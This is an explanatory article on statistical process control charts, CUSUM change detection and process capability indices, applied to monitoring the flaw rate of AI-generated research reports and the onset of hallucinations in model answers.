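# Statistical process control charts applied to streams of research outputs

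## What is statistical process control, and what would it mean to apply it to research?

Statistical process control (SPC) is a way of monitoring a production process through its output. Someone measures a property of the product at regular intervals, plots the measurements in time order, and intervenes only when the plot shows a change too large or too persistent to be ordinary fluctuation. Factories have used SPC for about a century, and hospitals and software companies have adopted it too. AI systems now produce research papers faster than people can read them, so SPC looks attractive for research as well. A research group could audit a sample of papers every week, plot the share with serious errors, and intervene when that share shifts. But this requires several things that a factory can usually take for granted and a research group cannot.

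### Shewhart's problem

The method goes back to Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on inspection at Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the American Bell System. In May 1924 he sent his superior a memo of about a page with a sketch of the first control chart. His department became part of Bell Telephone Laboratories when it opened the following year, which is why people usually credit the chart to Bell Labs.

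No two parts come off a production line exactly alike, so a manager's figures go up and down every week whatever anybody does. The manager has to decide when to act on them, and can go wrong by missing a real change or by reacting to a change that never happened. The second mistake does more harm than one might expect.

Suppose an operator turns steel shafts on a lathe and measures each one. When a shaft comes out 0.01 mm too thick, he moves the tool by 0.01 mm to compensate, and when the next is too thin, he moves it back. If the lathe was fine all along and the deviations were pure chance, each new shaft carries its own random error plus the reversed error of the one before. Compared with leaving the lathe alone, his adjustments double the variance of the diameters and increase their spread (standard deviation) by about 41%.

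Shewhart's solution was to sort variation by its cause. Common causes are part of the process itself, such as the slight vibration of the lathe, small differences in the hardness of the steel, and the temperature of the workshop. A special cause is a disturbance that can be found and removed, such as a chipped tool or a delivery of the wrong steel. Shewhart called these "chance" and "assignable" causes. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught the method to Japanese managers in 1950, popularized the current names. The two kinds of cause call for different remedies, usually from different people. An operator can replace a chipped tool. But workers on the shop floor can do little about the vibration of an old lathe, so if that is spoiling the shafts, management has to buy a better one.

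A process affected only by common causes is stable, or "in statistical control". The probability distribution of its measurements stays the same over time, so an engineer can predict how the next thousand shafts will vary, though not the exact measurement of the next one. Interest in the method revived in the United States around 1980. Woodall, a statistician at Virginia Tech who has studied the subject for about forty years, recalls a "quality revolution" prompted by Japanese competition. He calls his field statistical process monitoring, which is more accurate because a chart doesn't control a process by itself.

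### Two kinds of limits and two phases

Suppose the shafts have a target diameter of 10 mm and the customer accepts anything from 9.95 to 10.05 mm. The diameter is the quality characteristic, the property plotted on the chart. The customer's two bounds are the specification limits. They depend on the bearing the shaft must fit, so they would stay the same if the factory bought a different lathe.

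Control limits are calculated from a process's own past output. If a lathe's past shafts average 10.00 mm in diameter with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, the usual convention of three standard deviations on either side puts the control limits at 9.97 and 10.03 mm. Suppose the lathe then produces a shaft of 10.04 mm, which the customer will accept. The operator should still check the lathe, because if the diameters are normally distributed, a stable lathe produces a shaft that far from the average less than once in ten thousand shafts.

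The opposite case is worse for the customer. An older lathe with a standard deviation of 0.03 mm has control limits of 9.91 and 10.09 mm. It can stay in statistical control while nearly one shaft in ten falls outside the specification. Because control limits describe how the process behaves rather than what the customer needs, a point inside them is no evidence that the product meets the specification.

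Control limits are computed from data, so the work has two phases. In Phase 1, an engineer collects measurements from past batches, perhaps 25 of them, computes trial limits and investigates the batches that fall outside. If she finds that one was made from the wrong steel, she drops it and recomputes the limits. If the remaining batches then look like draws from a single distribution, she has a baseline. In Phase 2, she freezes the limits, plots each new batch as it arrives and investigates any point outside them. Phase 1 can also fail, because the past data may never have been stable, in which case she has no baseline for monitoring new batches.

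### The same parts in research

Every one of these terms has a plausible counterpart in a research group that relies on AI.

| | Lathe | AI research pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One shaft | One report, proof or experiment |
| Process | Machine, steel, operator, settings | Model, prompts, tools and review steps |
| Quality characteristic | Diameter | Some mark of quality, such as whether an audit finds a serious flaw |
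| Common causes | Vibration, small differences in the steel | Chance in the model's sampling, questions of varying difficulty |
| Special causes | Chipped tool, wrong steel | Broken search tool, corrupted dataset, an unnoticed change to a prompt |
| Specification | Diameters the customer accepts | Rate of flaws the readers can tolerate |
| Phase 1 | 25 past batches | 25 past weeks of audited reports |

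Some of these entries involve a choice, such as what to count as the process. It has to include the review steps. Many pipelines have a second model that rejects weak drafts before anyone sees them, and if that model starts accepting weaker drafts, the share of flawed reports will rise even if the model that writes them hasn't changed. A chart of the finished reports would show the increase but not which step caused it.

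The quality characteristic is the hardest entry to fill. Anyone who measures a diameter with a micrometer gets nearly the same number. For research, the simplest candidate is a pass/fail verdict on whether the report contains a serious flaw, meaning an error that would change its main conclusion. This verdict ignores other differences in quality, so a dull but correct report and a brilliant one both pass. But two careful auditors could in principle agree on it, which can't be said of a score out of ten for "importance".

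### Why the idea attracts now

When research was produced at human speed, people could more or less keep up with checking it. The clearest sign in 2026 that they no longer could came from mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on unsolved problems, all produced by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The remaining 719 fall into 372 families, each covering one problem or group of results.

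The papers took little prompting or computing to produce. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family counts as one result, the total is about 1,100 hours.

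Reading all 719 manuscripts would take one person years. One of the papers runs to 199 pages. In theoretical computer science alone, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 papers in 40 families, and only a small number of specialists could referee many of them. If a specialist needed two weeks per manuscript, which is a guess, the whole set would take one person about thirty years. Even if that guess is five times too high, the work would take more than five years. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, describe the release as more than human referees could get through in any reasonable time, and expect software to do most such checking in future, if it is done at all.

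Software already does part of the checking. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This check establishes whether the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person must still confirm that the statement matches the original problem. OpenAI warned that some of the other results, which number well over 200, could have issues. *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026) reports that OpenAI published on the advice of a panel of mathematicians, who had recommended releasing results before people had finished checking them, or even understood them all. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, supported this, arguing that it is a waste for people to keep working towards theorems that already have a proof.

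Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 repaired proofs by 10 October, in addition to the three withdrawn ones, and remarked that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. Seventeen out of 722 is a little over 2%. This figure includes only the flaws people had noticed in four days, and the papers they looked at were not chosen at random, so it is not a reliable estimate of the rate of flaws in the collection.

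A random sample would do much better. Suppose auditors drew 100 of the 719 manuscripts at random, checked them properly and found serious flaws in 10. They could then estimate the rate for the whole collection at roughly 5% to 16%, with about a seventh of the work of reading everything. This is ordinary survey sampling. Auditors using SPC would repeat it every week on new output to see whether the rate changes.

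The October release does not suit that second step because it arrived as one batch, which gives one point, and a chart needs a sequence. Constantin also notes that two of the results did not come from the standard procedure, including a theorem about the Riemann zeta function whose write-up a human edited for readability. A careful statistician would leave those two off the chart as products of a different process. The withdrawals are also hard to count. A single sign error led to the withdrawal of all three papers. Retraction Watch explains that it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and with it a construction on which the other two depended, so it could count as three flaws or one. The simplest charts for pass/fail data treat each unit as an independent draw, so for papers that build on each other, they would overstate the evidence from the three failures.

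### An invented pipeline

A hypothetical pipeline produces 400 research reports every week. Each week, auditors draw 100 of the reports at random and check them closely for serious flaws. Normally 10% of all the reports have a serious flaw. Then something changes, and the rate rises to 15%.

This is a substantial deterioration for the people who rely on the reports, who now get 60 seriously flawed reports a week instead of 40. It is harder to notice in the audit, where the number of flagged reports rises from about 10 to about 15, because the count in a sample of 100 varies even when the true rate stays at 10%. If each report independently has a 10% chance of a flaw, the auditors will find between 5 and 15 flawed reports in roughly 94 weeks out of 100, and 15 or more in about one week in fourteen. After the rate has risen to 15%, they will still find 10 or fewer in about one week in ten.

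One Monday the head of the pipeline sees the number 15 on a sheet and has to decide whether to do anything, which is Shewhart's question again. If she rewrites the prompts after every bad week, she is like the operator who moves the tool after every shaft, and each rewrite also creates a slightly different process with its own unknown rate. But ignoring every bad week may mean sending out 20 extra flawed reports a week for months. A control chart gives her a consistent rule for this decision, with known odds of a false alarm.

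Even with a perfect rule of this kind, she couldn't tell from the chart which individual reports are flawed. In a normal week, about 30 of the 300 unaudited reports have serious flaws. The chart helps her judge whether the pipeline as a whole still behaves as it did when she last had reason to trust it.

Control charts rely on two assumptions. The first is that the process is stable, meaning that this pipeline has a single flaw rate, which stays at 10% until some particular event shifts it. A factory can use the same lathe to make the same shaft every day, but a research pipeline may get a new model in the spring and new questions every week, and questions differ in difficulty far more than steel bars differ in hardness.

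The other assumption is that someone can measure the quality characteristic promptly. The arithmetic above assumes that an auditor knows by the end of the week whether a report has a serious flaw. Measuring a shaft with a micrometer takes seconds, but a wrong conclusion in a research report can look sound to a competent reader, and it may take a failed replication months later to expose it. If the auditors catch only half of the serious flaws, the chart will hover around 5 a week instead of 10. If they then get better at catching flaws, the line will rise even though the reports are no worse.

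## How do Shewhart and CUSUM charts detect a change?

A Shewhart chart compares each week's result with fixed limits, without taking earlier weeks into account. A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of small deviations, so several mildly bad weeks in a row can trigger an alarm even if none of them would alone. When the share of flawed reports rises from 10% to 15%, a CUSUM chart takes about half as long to signal as a Shewhart chart with a similar rate of false alarms.

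### Building a Shewhart chart

The simplest case is the lathe, whose shafts have a mean diameter of 10.00 mm and a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. Every hour an engineer measures five shafts and plots their average on a chart whose centre line is the long-run mean. The control limits depend on the standard error, which measures how much an average of five shafts varies by chance. It equals the standard deviation of single shafts divided by the square root of five, or about 0.0045 mm. The limits are three standard errors on either side of the centre line, at 9.987 and 10.013 mm. They are tighter than the limits for single shafts because chance errors partly cancel in an average.

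Averaging makes small changes easier to see. Suppose a worn tool increases the mean diameter by 0.01 mm, which is one standard deviation. Based on figures in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chart that plots single shafts signals after an average of 44 shafts, while one that plots averages of five shafts signals after an average of about 4.5 points, or 22 shafts.

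If the lathe is stable and the averages follow a normal distribution, each point has a 0.27% chance, or 1 in 370, of falling outside the limits and causing a false alarm. The engineer will therefore wait 370 points on average for a false alarm. This is the average run length (ARL), which equals one divided by the chance of a signal when every point has the same independent chance. The actual wait varies widely. Half of all stable processes would produce a false alarm within 257 points, and one in ten within 39.

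The same division gives the delay after a real change. If a shift raises the chance of a point outside the limits to 10%, the chart signals after ten points on average. An engineer wants a long ARL while the process is stable and a short one after it changes, but moving the limits lengthens or shortens both. With limits at two standard errors instead of three, a stable process produces a false alarm every 22 points on average, which for hourly measurements is about one a day. Many factories keep the three-sigma limits and add the Western Electric rules, which also treat certain patterns inside the limits as signals, such as a long run of points on one side of the centre line. These rules detect small shifts sooner, but according to the textbook chapter, they also make false alarms far more common.

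### Pass/fail data

The pipeline's weekly share of flawed reports goes on a p-chart (p for proportion), which differs from the lathe's chart only in its standard error. With a normal flaw rate p and n audited reports, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/100) = 0.03.

The limits are therefore 0.10 ± 0.09, or 0.01 and 0.19. A week with 19 flawed reports is exactly on the upper limit and does not count as a signal, but a week with 20 does. The 15 on the Monday sheet is within the limits, so by this rule she should leave the pipeline alone.

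A week with no flawed reports would also be a signal. If the true rate is 10%, such a week happens about once in 38,000 weeks, and the most likely explanation would be that the auditors had stopped catching flaws.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each count if every report has the same independent chance of a flaw and the auditors catch every flaw. At a rate of 10%, the chance of a signal in any one week is about 0.2%, so the ARL is about 500 weeks, or nearly ten years. At 15%, the weekly chance is 10.7%, and the ARL drops to 9.4 weeks. During those weeks, the pipeline releases about 190 more flawed reports than it would have at 10%. About one time in ten, the chart takes more than 20 weeks to signal.

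She could shorten the delay by auditing more reports. For an even chance of a signal in the first week after the rise, the upper limit must be 15%, so three standard errors must equal five percentage points. That takes 324 audits a week out of 400 reports, which saves little work over reading them all.

All these figures also assume that she knows the normal rate is exactly 10%. In practice she estimates it in Phase 1 from 25 weeks of 100 audits each, and about one time in twenty the estimate will be 9% or lower. At 9%, the upper limit drops to 17.6%, so 18 flawed reports are enough for a signal, and false alarms come every 100 weeks instead of every 500. If the estimate is 11%, she needs 21 flawed reports, and the chart takes 15 weeks to signal the rise to 15%. The lathe has the same problem, according to the textbook chapter, because a Phase 1 study of the usual size underestimates the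 standard deviation half the time, which makes the limits too narrow.

### Building a CUSUM chart

Suppose the audits find 16, 14, 17, 13 and 16 flawed reports in five successive weeks. None reaches 20, so the p-chart gives no signal. But five weeks in a row well above the usual 10 would be very unlikely if the process were stable. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, uses this kind of evidence.

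The obvious version would add up each week's excess over 10. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, explains why this doesn't work. Even when nothing has changed, chance errors accumulate and the total wanders further and further from zero. Page's chart fixes this by giving each observation a score that is negative on average while the process is stable, and by setting the total back to zero whenever it would go below. After each observation the new total is

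Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score),

and the chart signals when S reaches a threshold h.

The best score for a report is based on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result at the changed rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. If the rate of flawed reports rises from 10% to 15%, the ratio is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 for a flawed report and 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944 for a sound one. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so their logarithms add, and a running sum of the logarithms measures the total evidence for the higher rate. With natural logarithms, each flawed report adds about 0.405 to the sum and each sound report subtracts about 0.057.

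One flawed report therefore outweighs seven sound ones, and the total stays level when about one report in eight is flawed. On average, the total falls by 0.0109 per report at a flaw rate of 10% and rises by 0.0122 per report at 15%.

Without the reset, the total would fall to about −57 after a year at the normal rate. If the rate then rose to 15%, the total would take another 46 weeks just to get back to zero.

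The table shows the chart over three normal weeks and the five bad ones, with h set at 6.3. It adds the scores a week at a time for brevity, so its totals differ slightly from those of a chart updated after every report.

| Week | True flaw rate | Flawed reports in 100 | Score for the week | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | −1.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 12 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 8 | −2.01 | 0 |
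| 4 | 15% | 16 | +1.69 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 15% | 14 | +0.76 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 15% | 17 | +2.15 | 4.60 |
| 7 | 15% | 13 | +0.30 | 4.89 |
| 8 | 15% | 16 | +1.69 | 6.58 |

The total crosses 6.3 in week 8. Bourazas explains that the point just after the total was last zero is an estimate of when the change happened. Here that is week 4, so the head of the pipeline should look for something that changed that week, such as a new prompt or a broken search tool. The average since then, 15.2 flawed reports in 100, estimates the new rate, but it tends to be a little high because alarms go off when counts happen to run high.

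The threshold of 6.3 comes from a standard approximation for a CUSUM with likelihood-ratio scores. Measured in reports, the ARLs are about

(eʰ − h − 1)/0.0109 with no change, and (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)/0.0122 after the rise to 15%.

The divisors are the average drifts down and up. With h = 6.3, the ARL with no change is about 49,000 audited reports, or 490 weeks, which is close to the p-chart's 500. After the rise, the chart signals in about 430 reports, or 4.3 weeks. If she checks the chart only at the end of each week, the average delay is just under five weeks.

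In the second formula, the total has to climb 6.3 at 0.0122 per report, which would take about 515 reports if it rose steadily. Resetting at zero shortens this by about 80 reports, because an early run of sound reports can't push the total below where it started. The approximation ignores the small amount by which the total overshoots h on the last report, so both true ARLs are slightly longer. For normal data, Bourazas gives a version by the statistician David Siegmund that corrects for this.

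The CUSUM chart thus saves about five weeks, or roughly 100 extra flawed reports, with the same number of audits.

### How much faster a CUSUM is

The advantage of one chart over the other depends on the size of the change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two charts for single, normally distributed measurements. The Shewhart chart has three-sigma limits. The CUSUM, which detects shifts in both directions, subtracts half a standard deviation from each deviation and signals when the total reaches five standard deviations.

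| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart ARL | CUSUM ARL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 370.40 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation more than four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, even though it gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only at three standard deviations, by about half an observation. The pipeline's rise from 10% to 15% is five more flawed reports per 100, or 1.67 standard errors, which is in the range where the CUSUM is faster.

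Raising the threshold of a CUSUM chart reduces false alarms much more than it delays detection, because the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only in proportion to it. According to average run lengths (ARLs) published by the statistical software company SAS, raising the threshold from four to six standard deviations lengthens the average interval between false alarms from 168 observations to 1,277, and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 8.4 observations to 12.4.

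The score in the pipeline example is tuned to a rise to 15%, but nobody knows in advance how bad a change will be. If the rate rises only to 12%, the same CUSUM takes about 24 weeks to signal, because the total still drifts slightly downward and reaches the threshold only by chance. The p-chart takes 68 weeks. She could tune the score to 12% instead, but the CUSUM would then react more slowly to large changes. To catch large jumps, people often run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM, as both the textbook chapter and Bourazas note. This gives more false alarms than either chart alone unless they widen the limits of both.

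The standard chart is also slow after a restart. When the head of the pipeline replaces a faulty prompt, she can't be sure the repair worked. Starting the total at half the threshold instead of zero makes the chart more sensitive for the next few weeks. In the textbook's example, this cuts the ARL for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35 and reduces the interval between false alarms only from 465 to 430.

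An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart performs about as well as a CUSUM chart. It plots an average that gives older points progressively less weight. With settings that match the CUSUM's 465 observations between false alarms, it detects a shift of one standard deviation in 10.36 observations, against 10.38 for the CUSUM. Either chart would suit the pipeline, though the CUSUM has clearer theory behind it.

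### The shortest possible delay

That theory rules out a much better chart. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) considered every rule for raising an alarm from a stream of independent observations, provided its ARL without a change was at least γ. He judged each rule by its worst-case delay, meaning the average delay for the least favourable time of change and the least favourable data before it. For a CUSUM, the average delay is longest when the total is at zero just as the change happens.

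Lorden showed that as false alarms become very rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

ln γ / D,

where D is the average likelihood-ratio score per observation after the change. D has a name of its own, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and measures how quickly evidence of the change builds up. He also showed that Page's CUSUM attains this delay in the limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the need for a limit. As the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, he proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. No rule with the same ARL before the change has a shorter worst-case delay.

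With the pipeline's values of γ (50,000 reports) and D (0.0122), Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 880 reports, twice what the CUSUM needs. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are far rarer than this, because each pass/fail verdict provides so little evidence that terms that vanish in the limit are still large. Moustakides's theorem doesn't require false alarms to be rare, so if the two flaw rates are right and the reports are independent, the head of the pipeline can't improve on the CUSUM's worst case by finding a better formula for the same verdicts.

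She can shorten the delay by doing more audits or accepting more false alarms. With 200 audits a week instead of 100, and the same interval of about 500 weeks between false alarms, the delay falls to about two and a half weeks. If she keeps to 100 audits but accepts one false alarm a year instead of one every nine or ten years, it falls to 2.6 weeks. If investigating an alarm takes an afternoon, the second option adds much less work than 100 more audits every week.

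Which chart is optimal also depends on the goal. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that, for a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart maximises the chance of an alarm at the moment of the change. Bourazas describes a three-sigma Shewhart chart as a CUSUM with a threshold of zero, tuned to a shift of six standard errors. In the pipeline, that shift would be a jump from 10% to about 28%. A broken search tool might cause a jump that large, but a slightly worse prompt probably wouldn't.

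The theorems also assume that the analyst knows exactly how the data are distributed before a change. Gordon and Pollak (1997) noted in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* that much less was known about cases where the analyst lacks this knowledge. They calculated false-alarm rates for charts that compare observations only with one another, such as by plotting each observation's difference from the first, so that the unknown starting level cancels out. Correlated outputs violate another assumption, that observations are independent. In one of Bourazas's examples, correlation reduced the ARL when there was no change from 200 to 38.

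### Hallucination as a change point

The theory also applies to observations other than weekly audits. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes monitoring deployed language models by reducing their work to a sequence of scores and raising an alarm when a statistic crosses a threshold. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the idea within a single answer. An answer may start out faithful to its sources and then begin to include invented material, and Itkin asked how many tokens (words or pieces of words) pass before a detector flags the change.

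He used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. His test set held 2,700 texts, 943 of them with at least one hallucination. The next token was hallucinated only 0.4% of the time after a faithful token, but 91% of the time after a hallucinated one. The typical hallucination therefore begins abruptly and lasts about 11 tokens, much like the sudden shift in the theory.

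For each token, Itkin computed 33 features, including the model's probability for the token and measures of whether the text followed from its source. He estimated that these features provide about 3.5 units of evidence per token after a hallucination begins, compared with 0.0122 per report in the pipeline. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a shortest delay of (ln 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

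Real detectors came nowhere near that. The table shows three of them at the same rate of false alarms.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset, in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model judging each token separately | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear model judging each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Neural network with memory, plus a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The delays are understated because they exclude the hallucinations each detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens. One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a lenient limit. His texts average about 120 tokens, so a user would see roughly one false alarm per text and still miss most hallucinations.

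Most of the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from judging each token better, and only 4.5 tokens of it came from adding up evidence over time. But in the pipeline, adding up evidence more than halves the delay. The difference is probably because one pass/fail verdict on a report gives almost no information about the overall flaw rate, so the chart has to combine hundreds of them. A hallucination is over after about 11 tokens, which leaves little time to accumulate evidence.

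Itkin traced much of the remaining gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence he had estimated in the features. Rescaling the score, adding features or changing the training objective made no difference. The limit of 1.3 tokens is rough because it treats neighbouring tokens as independent, which they aren't, and applies a formula for very rare false alarms to a case where they are common. Itkin advises reading it as an order of magnitude, and a different estimate of the evidence raised it to 1.6. The detectors still take several times longer than either figure.

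### Is a control chart a hypothesis test?

Each point on a Shewhart chart looks like a test of the hypothesis that the process hasn't changed, with a 0.27% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this view is right. Joseph Juran, who worked on quality control at Western Electric in the 1920s, described the chart as a test of significance that never stops. George Box and Geoffrey Vining also saw control charts as repeated hypothesis testing. Deming thought this view was wrong and that teaching it did harm.

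Deming's objection was partly about the probabilities. The 0.27% figure holds for a stable process with normally distributed measurements and a known mean and standard deviation. No real process meets these conditions exactly, so Deming held that nobody could calculate the chance that a signal is false. If nothing is assumed about the shape of the distribution, the only guarantee is that at most one point in nine lies beyond three standard deviations. Shewhart had defended the three-sigma limits because they worked economically in practice, and Deming accepted that justification.

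He also saw a different purpose for charts, which is to help a manager judge whether searching for a special cause is likely to be worthwhile. A test checks whether a hypothesis is exactly true, and with enough data it will reject almost any hypothesis about a real process. If the pipeline grew until auditors could check 10,000 reports a week, the control limits would lie less than one percentage point from the centre line, and a rise in the flaw rate from 10% to 11% would cause a signal in more than half of all weeks. The rise would be real, but finding its cause might cost more than the extra flaws do.

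However, choosing between charts requires a way to compare them. The finding that a CUSUM signals in about four weeks where a p-chart takes nine depends on the kind of probability model that Deming distrusted. Without such a model, we would have to guess at a value for h.

Woodall argues that much of the disagreement comes from mixing up the two phases. In Phase 1, the engineer is still looking for a baseline, which is closer to exploratory data analysis than to a formal test, and Deming's warnings apply fully. In Phase 2, checking each new point against that baseline does resemble repeated testing. Even then, a single significance level would be misleading, because a chart that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm on a stable process, and the ARL describes the chart's behaviour better.

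The head of the pipeline can't use the figure of 500 weeks between false alarms to decide whether her first 25 weeks were stable, because that figure assumes a stable rate of 10%. She first has to check those weeks for changes of model, unusual batches of questions and differences between auditors.

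## Can a stable process still produce bad research?

A stable process can still produce bad research, just as the older lathe stayed in statistical control while nearly one shaft in ten fell outside the specification. If 10% of the pipeline's reports have a serious flaw every week, readers receive about 2,000 seriously flawed reports a year, but the p-chart has no change to detect. There would also be no change to detect if the rate had always been 30%.

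These flaws come from common causes. Deming wrote in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that pointing out a defective item to a worker whose output is in statistical control is demoralising and costly, because the fault isn't the worker's. He made the same point with his red bead experiment. To get the pipeline's flaw rate below 10%, whoever runs it has to change the process, such as by using a better model or adding a review step.

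### Cp and Cpk

Process capability is how well the output of a stable process meets its specification. Engineers often express it as an index. The simplest, Cp, divides the width of the specification by the width of the process, which they take to be six standard deviations:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ.

USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, and σ is the standard deviation of single items. The customer accepts shafts from 9.95 to 10.05 mm, so a lathe with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm has a Cp of 0.10/0.06 = 1.67. The older lathe, with a standard deviation of 0.03 mm, has a Cp of 0.56.

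Cp ignores where the process is centred. If someone sets the better lathe wrongly and its shafts average 10.04 mm, about one in six will be too thick, but Cp will still be 1.67. Cpk corrects for this by measuring the distance from the process mean μ to the nearer limit:

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ)/3σ and (μ − LSL)/3σ.

For the badly set lathe, this is 0.01/0.03 = 0.33. When the mean is exactly in the middle, Cpk equals Cp.

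According to *What is Process Capability?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, a centred process with normally distributed output and a Cp of 1 puts 0.27% of items outside the specification. This falls to 64 per million at a Cp of 1.33 and two per billion at 2. Car makers have commonly required suppliers to reach a Cpk of at least 1.33.

### Why stability comes first

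Deming noted in *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) that a process's capability can be calculated only once the process has reached a state of control. The standard *ASTM E2281-15* (2015) makes this condition part of the definition. SAS's *Assumptions and Terminology for Capability Indices* explains that an unstable process has no single distribution, and so no fixed μ or σ to estimate.

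Steiner, Abraham and MacKay give an example of calculating the index anyway in *Understanding Process Capability Indices*. They took 100 shaft diameters in 25 groups of four, with one group outside the control limits. A common way to calculate Cpk estimates σ only from the variation within each group, and this gave 1.71, a comfortable pass. When they estimated σ from all 100 shafts together, which includes the movement between groups, the index, which engineers then call Ppk, fell to 1.32. They then altered the data so that the group averages moved less and the chart looked stable. Cpk was still 1.71, while Ppk rose to 1.48.

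Sampling can hide instability too. In another of their examples, a tool wears down until someone replaces it, and the last parts before each replacement fall outside the specification. An engineer who measures only the first five parts after each replacement will see a stable chart and a high index.

Steiner and colleagues allow an exception. If someone always replaces the tool early enough, every part can meet the specification even though the average keeps drifting. The process is unstable by the usual test, but the drift follows a known pattern, so an engineer can still predict the output.

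### Objections to the indices

The reject rates above assume a normal distribution. Suppose only the upper limit matters and it lies three standard deviations above the mean, so the index is 1. Then 0.135% of items exceed the limit if the output is normal, but 1.8% do if it follows an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. That is more than 13 times as many. NIST suggests transforming the data to make them roughly normal, or replacing the standard deviation with percentiles of the actual output. Estimating those percentiles takes a lot of data, because only one item in 740 exceeds the highest of them.

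The index is also only an estimate. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) notes that factories often calculate it from 20 to 50 items, and that a process whose true Cpk equals the required value has about a 50% chance of approval. With 32 items and a true Cpk of 1.33, the paper's formula gives a standard error of about 0.18, so estimates from 1.0 to 1.7 would be unsurprising. The paper proposes a higher pass mark when wrongly approving a process costs more than wrongly rejecting one. If it costs 19 times as much, a factory that measures 32 items would need an estimate of about 1.69 to satisfy a requirement of 1.33. With the higher pass mark, the factory would also reject more good processes.

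Some critics would drop the indices altogether. Pyzdek Institute's *It's Time to Ditch Process Capability Indices*, a consultant's blog post, recommends still checking whether a process is stable and meets its specification, but leaving out the summary number. A Cpk of 1 can come from a precise lathe set wrong or an imprecise one set right, and these need different repairs. Steiner and colleagues would keep an index but require suppliers to send a control chart and a histogram with it, based on at least 100 items.

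Sending control charts to a customer helps only if the customer looks at them. *Discussion* (Steiner and MacKay, 2000) describes a car-parts supplier that sent a control chart with every shipment of pulleys. Every chart was a photocopy of the same early study, and both companies were happy with the arrangement.

A pass/fail verdict avoids the problem of normality because it doesn't require assuming that a measurement, such as a diameter, is normally distributed. Advantive's *Capability analysis for attributes* explains that capability is then the long-run average on the p-chart, which for this pipeline is a flaw rate of 10%. Stability still matters, because a rate of 5% for the first half of the year and 15% for the second also averages 10%, but readers should expect 15% next week.

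### What would a specification for research be?

A shaft's specification limits come from the bearing it has to fit. For a research pipeline, the natural specification is a tolerated rate of serious flaws, and the right rate depends on how people use the reports.

The ratio that Jiang and Yang use for approving a process also works for a single report. If relying on a flawed report is λ times as bad as discarding a sound one, relying on a report is worthwhile when its chance of being flawed is at most 1/(1 + λ).

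λ may be small for exploratory work. A researcher who uses the reports to choose her next experiment loses perhaps a week if she relies on a flawed one, and loses a promising lead if she throws away a sound one. At a flaw rate of 10%, she should use the reports if λ is at most 9. But if a report supports a decision to release a powerful AI system, relying on a flawed report might be 999 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the highest tolerable flaw rate would be 0.1%. The number 999 is invented, and any real specification would depend on a similar guess.

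Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, tried setting specifications for two commercial AI systems. One estimates free deck space on oil platforms, and the people responsible for it required acceptable estimates for 70% of images. The other detects card fraud and had to catch 98% of frauds. Both tasks have answers that someone can check. One of the four practitioners interviewed for the paper doubted that anyone could set such a limit for very abstract problems, and much research deals with problems like that.

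They also adapted Cpk, dividing the margin above the specification by the uncertainty of the estimate instead of the spread of the output. The deck system got 35 of 42 images right and scored 1.12. With four times as many images and the same success rate, it would score about 2.2 without having improved. This score is useful as a measure of how sure the testers are that the system meets its specification, but it doesn't measure capability in the factory sense.

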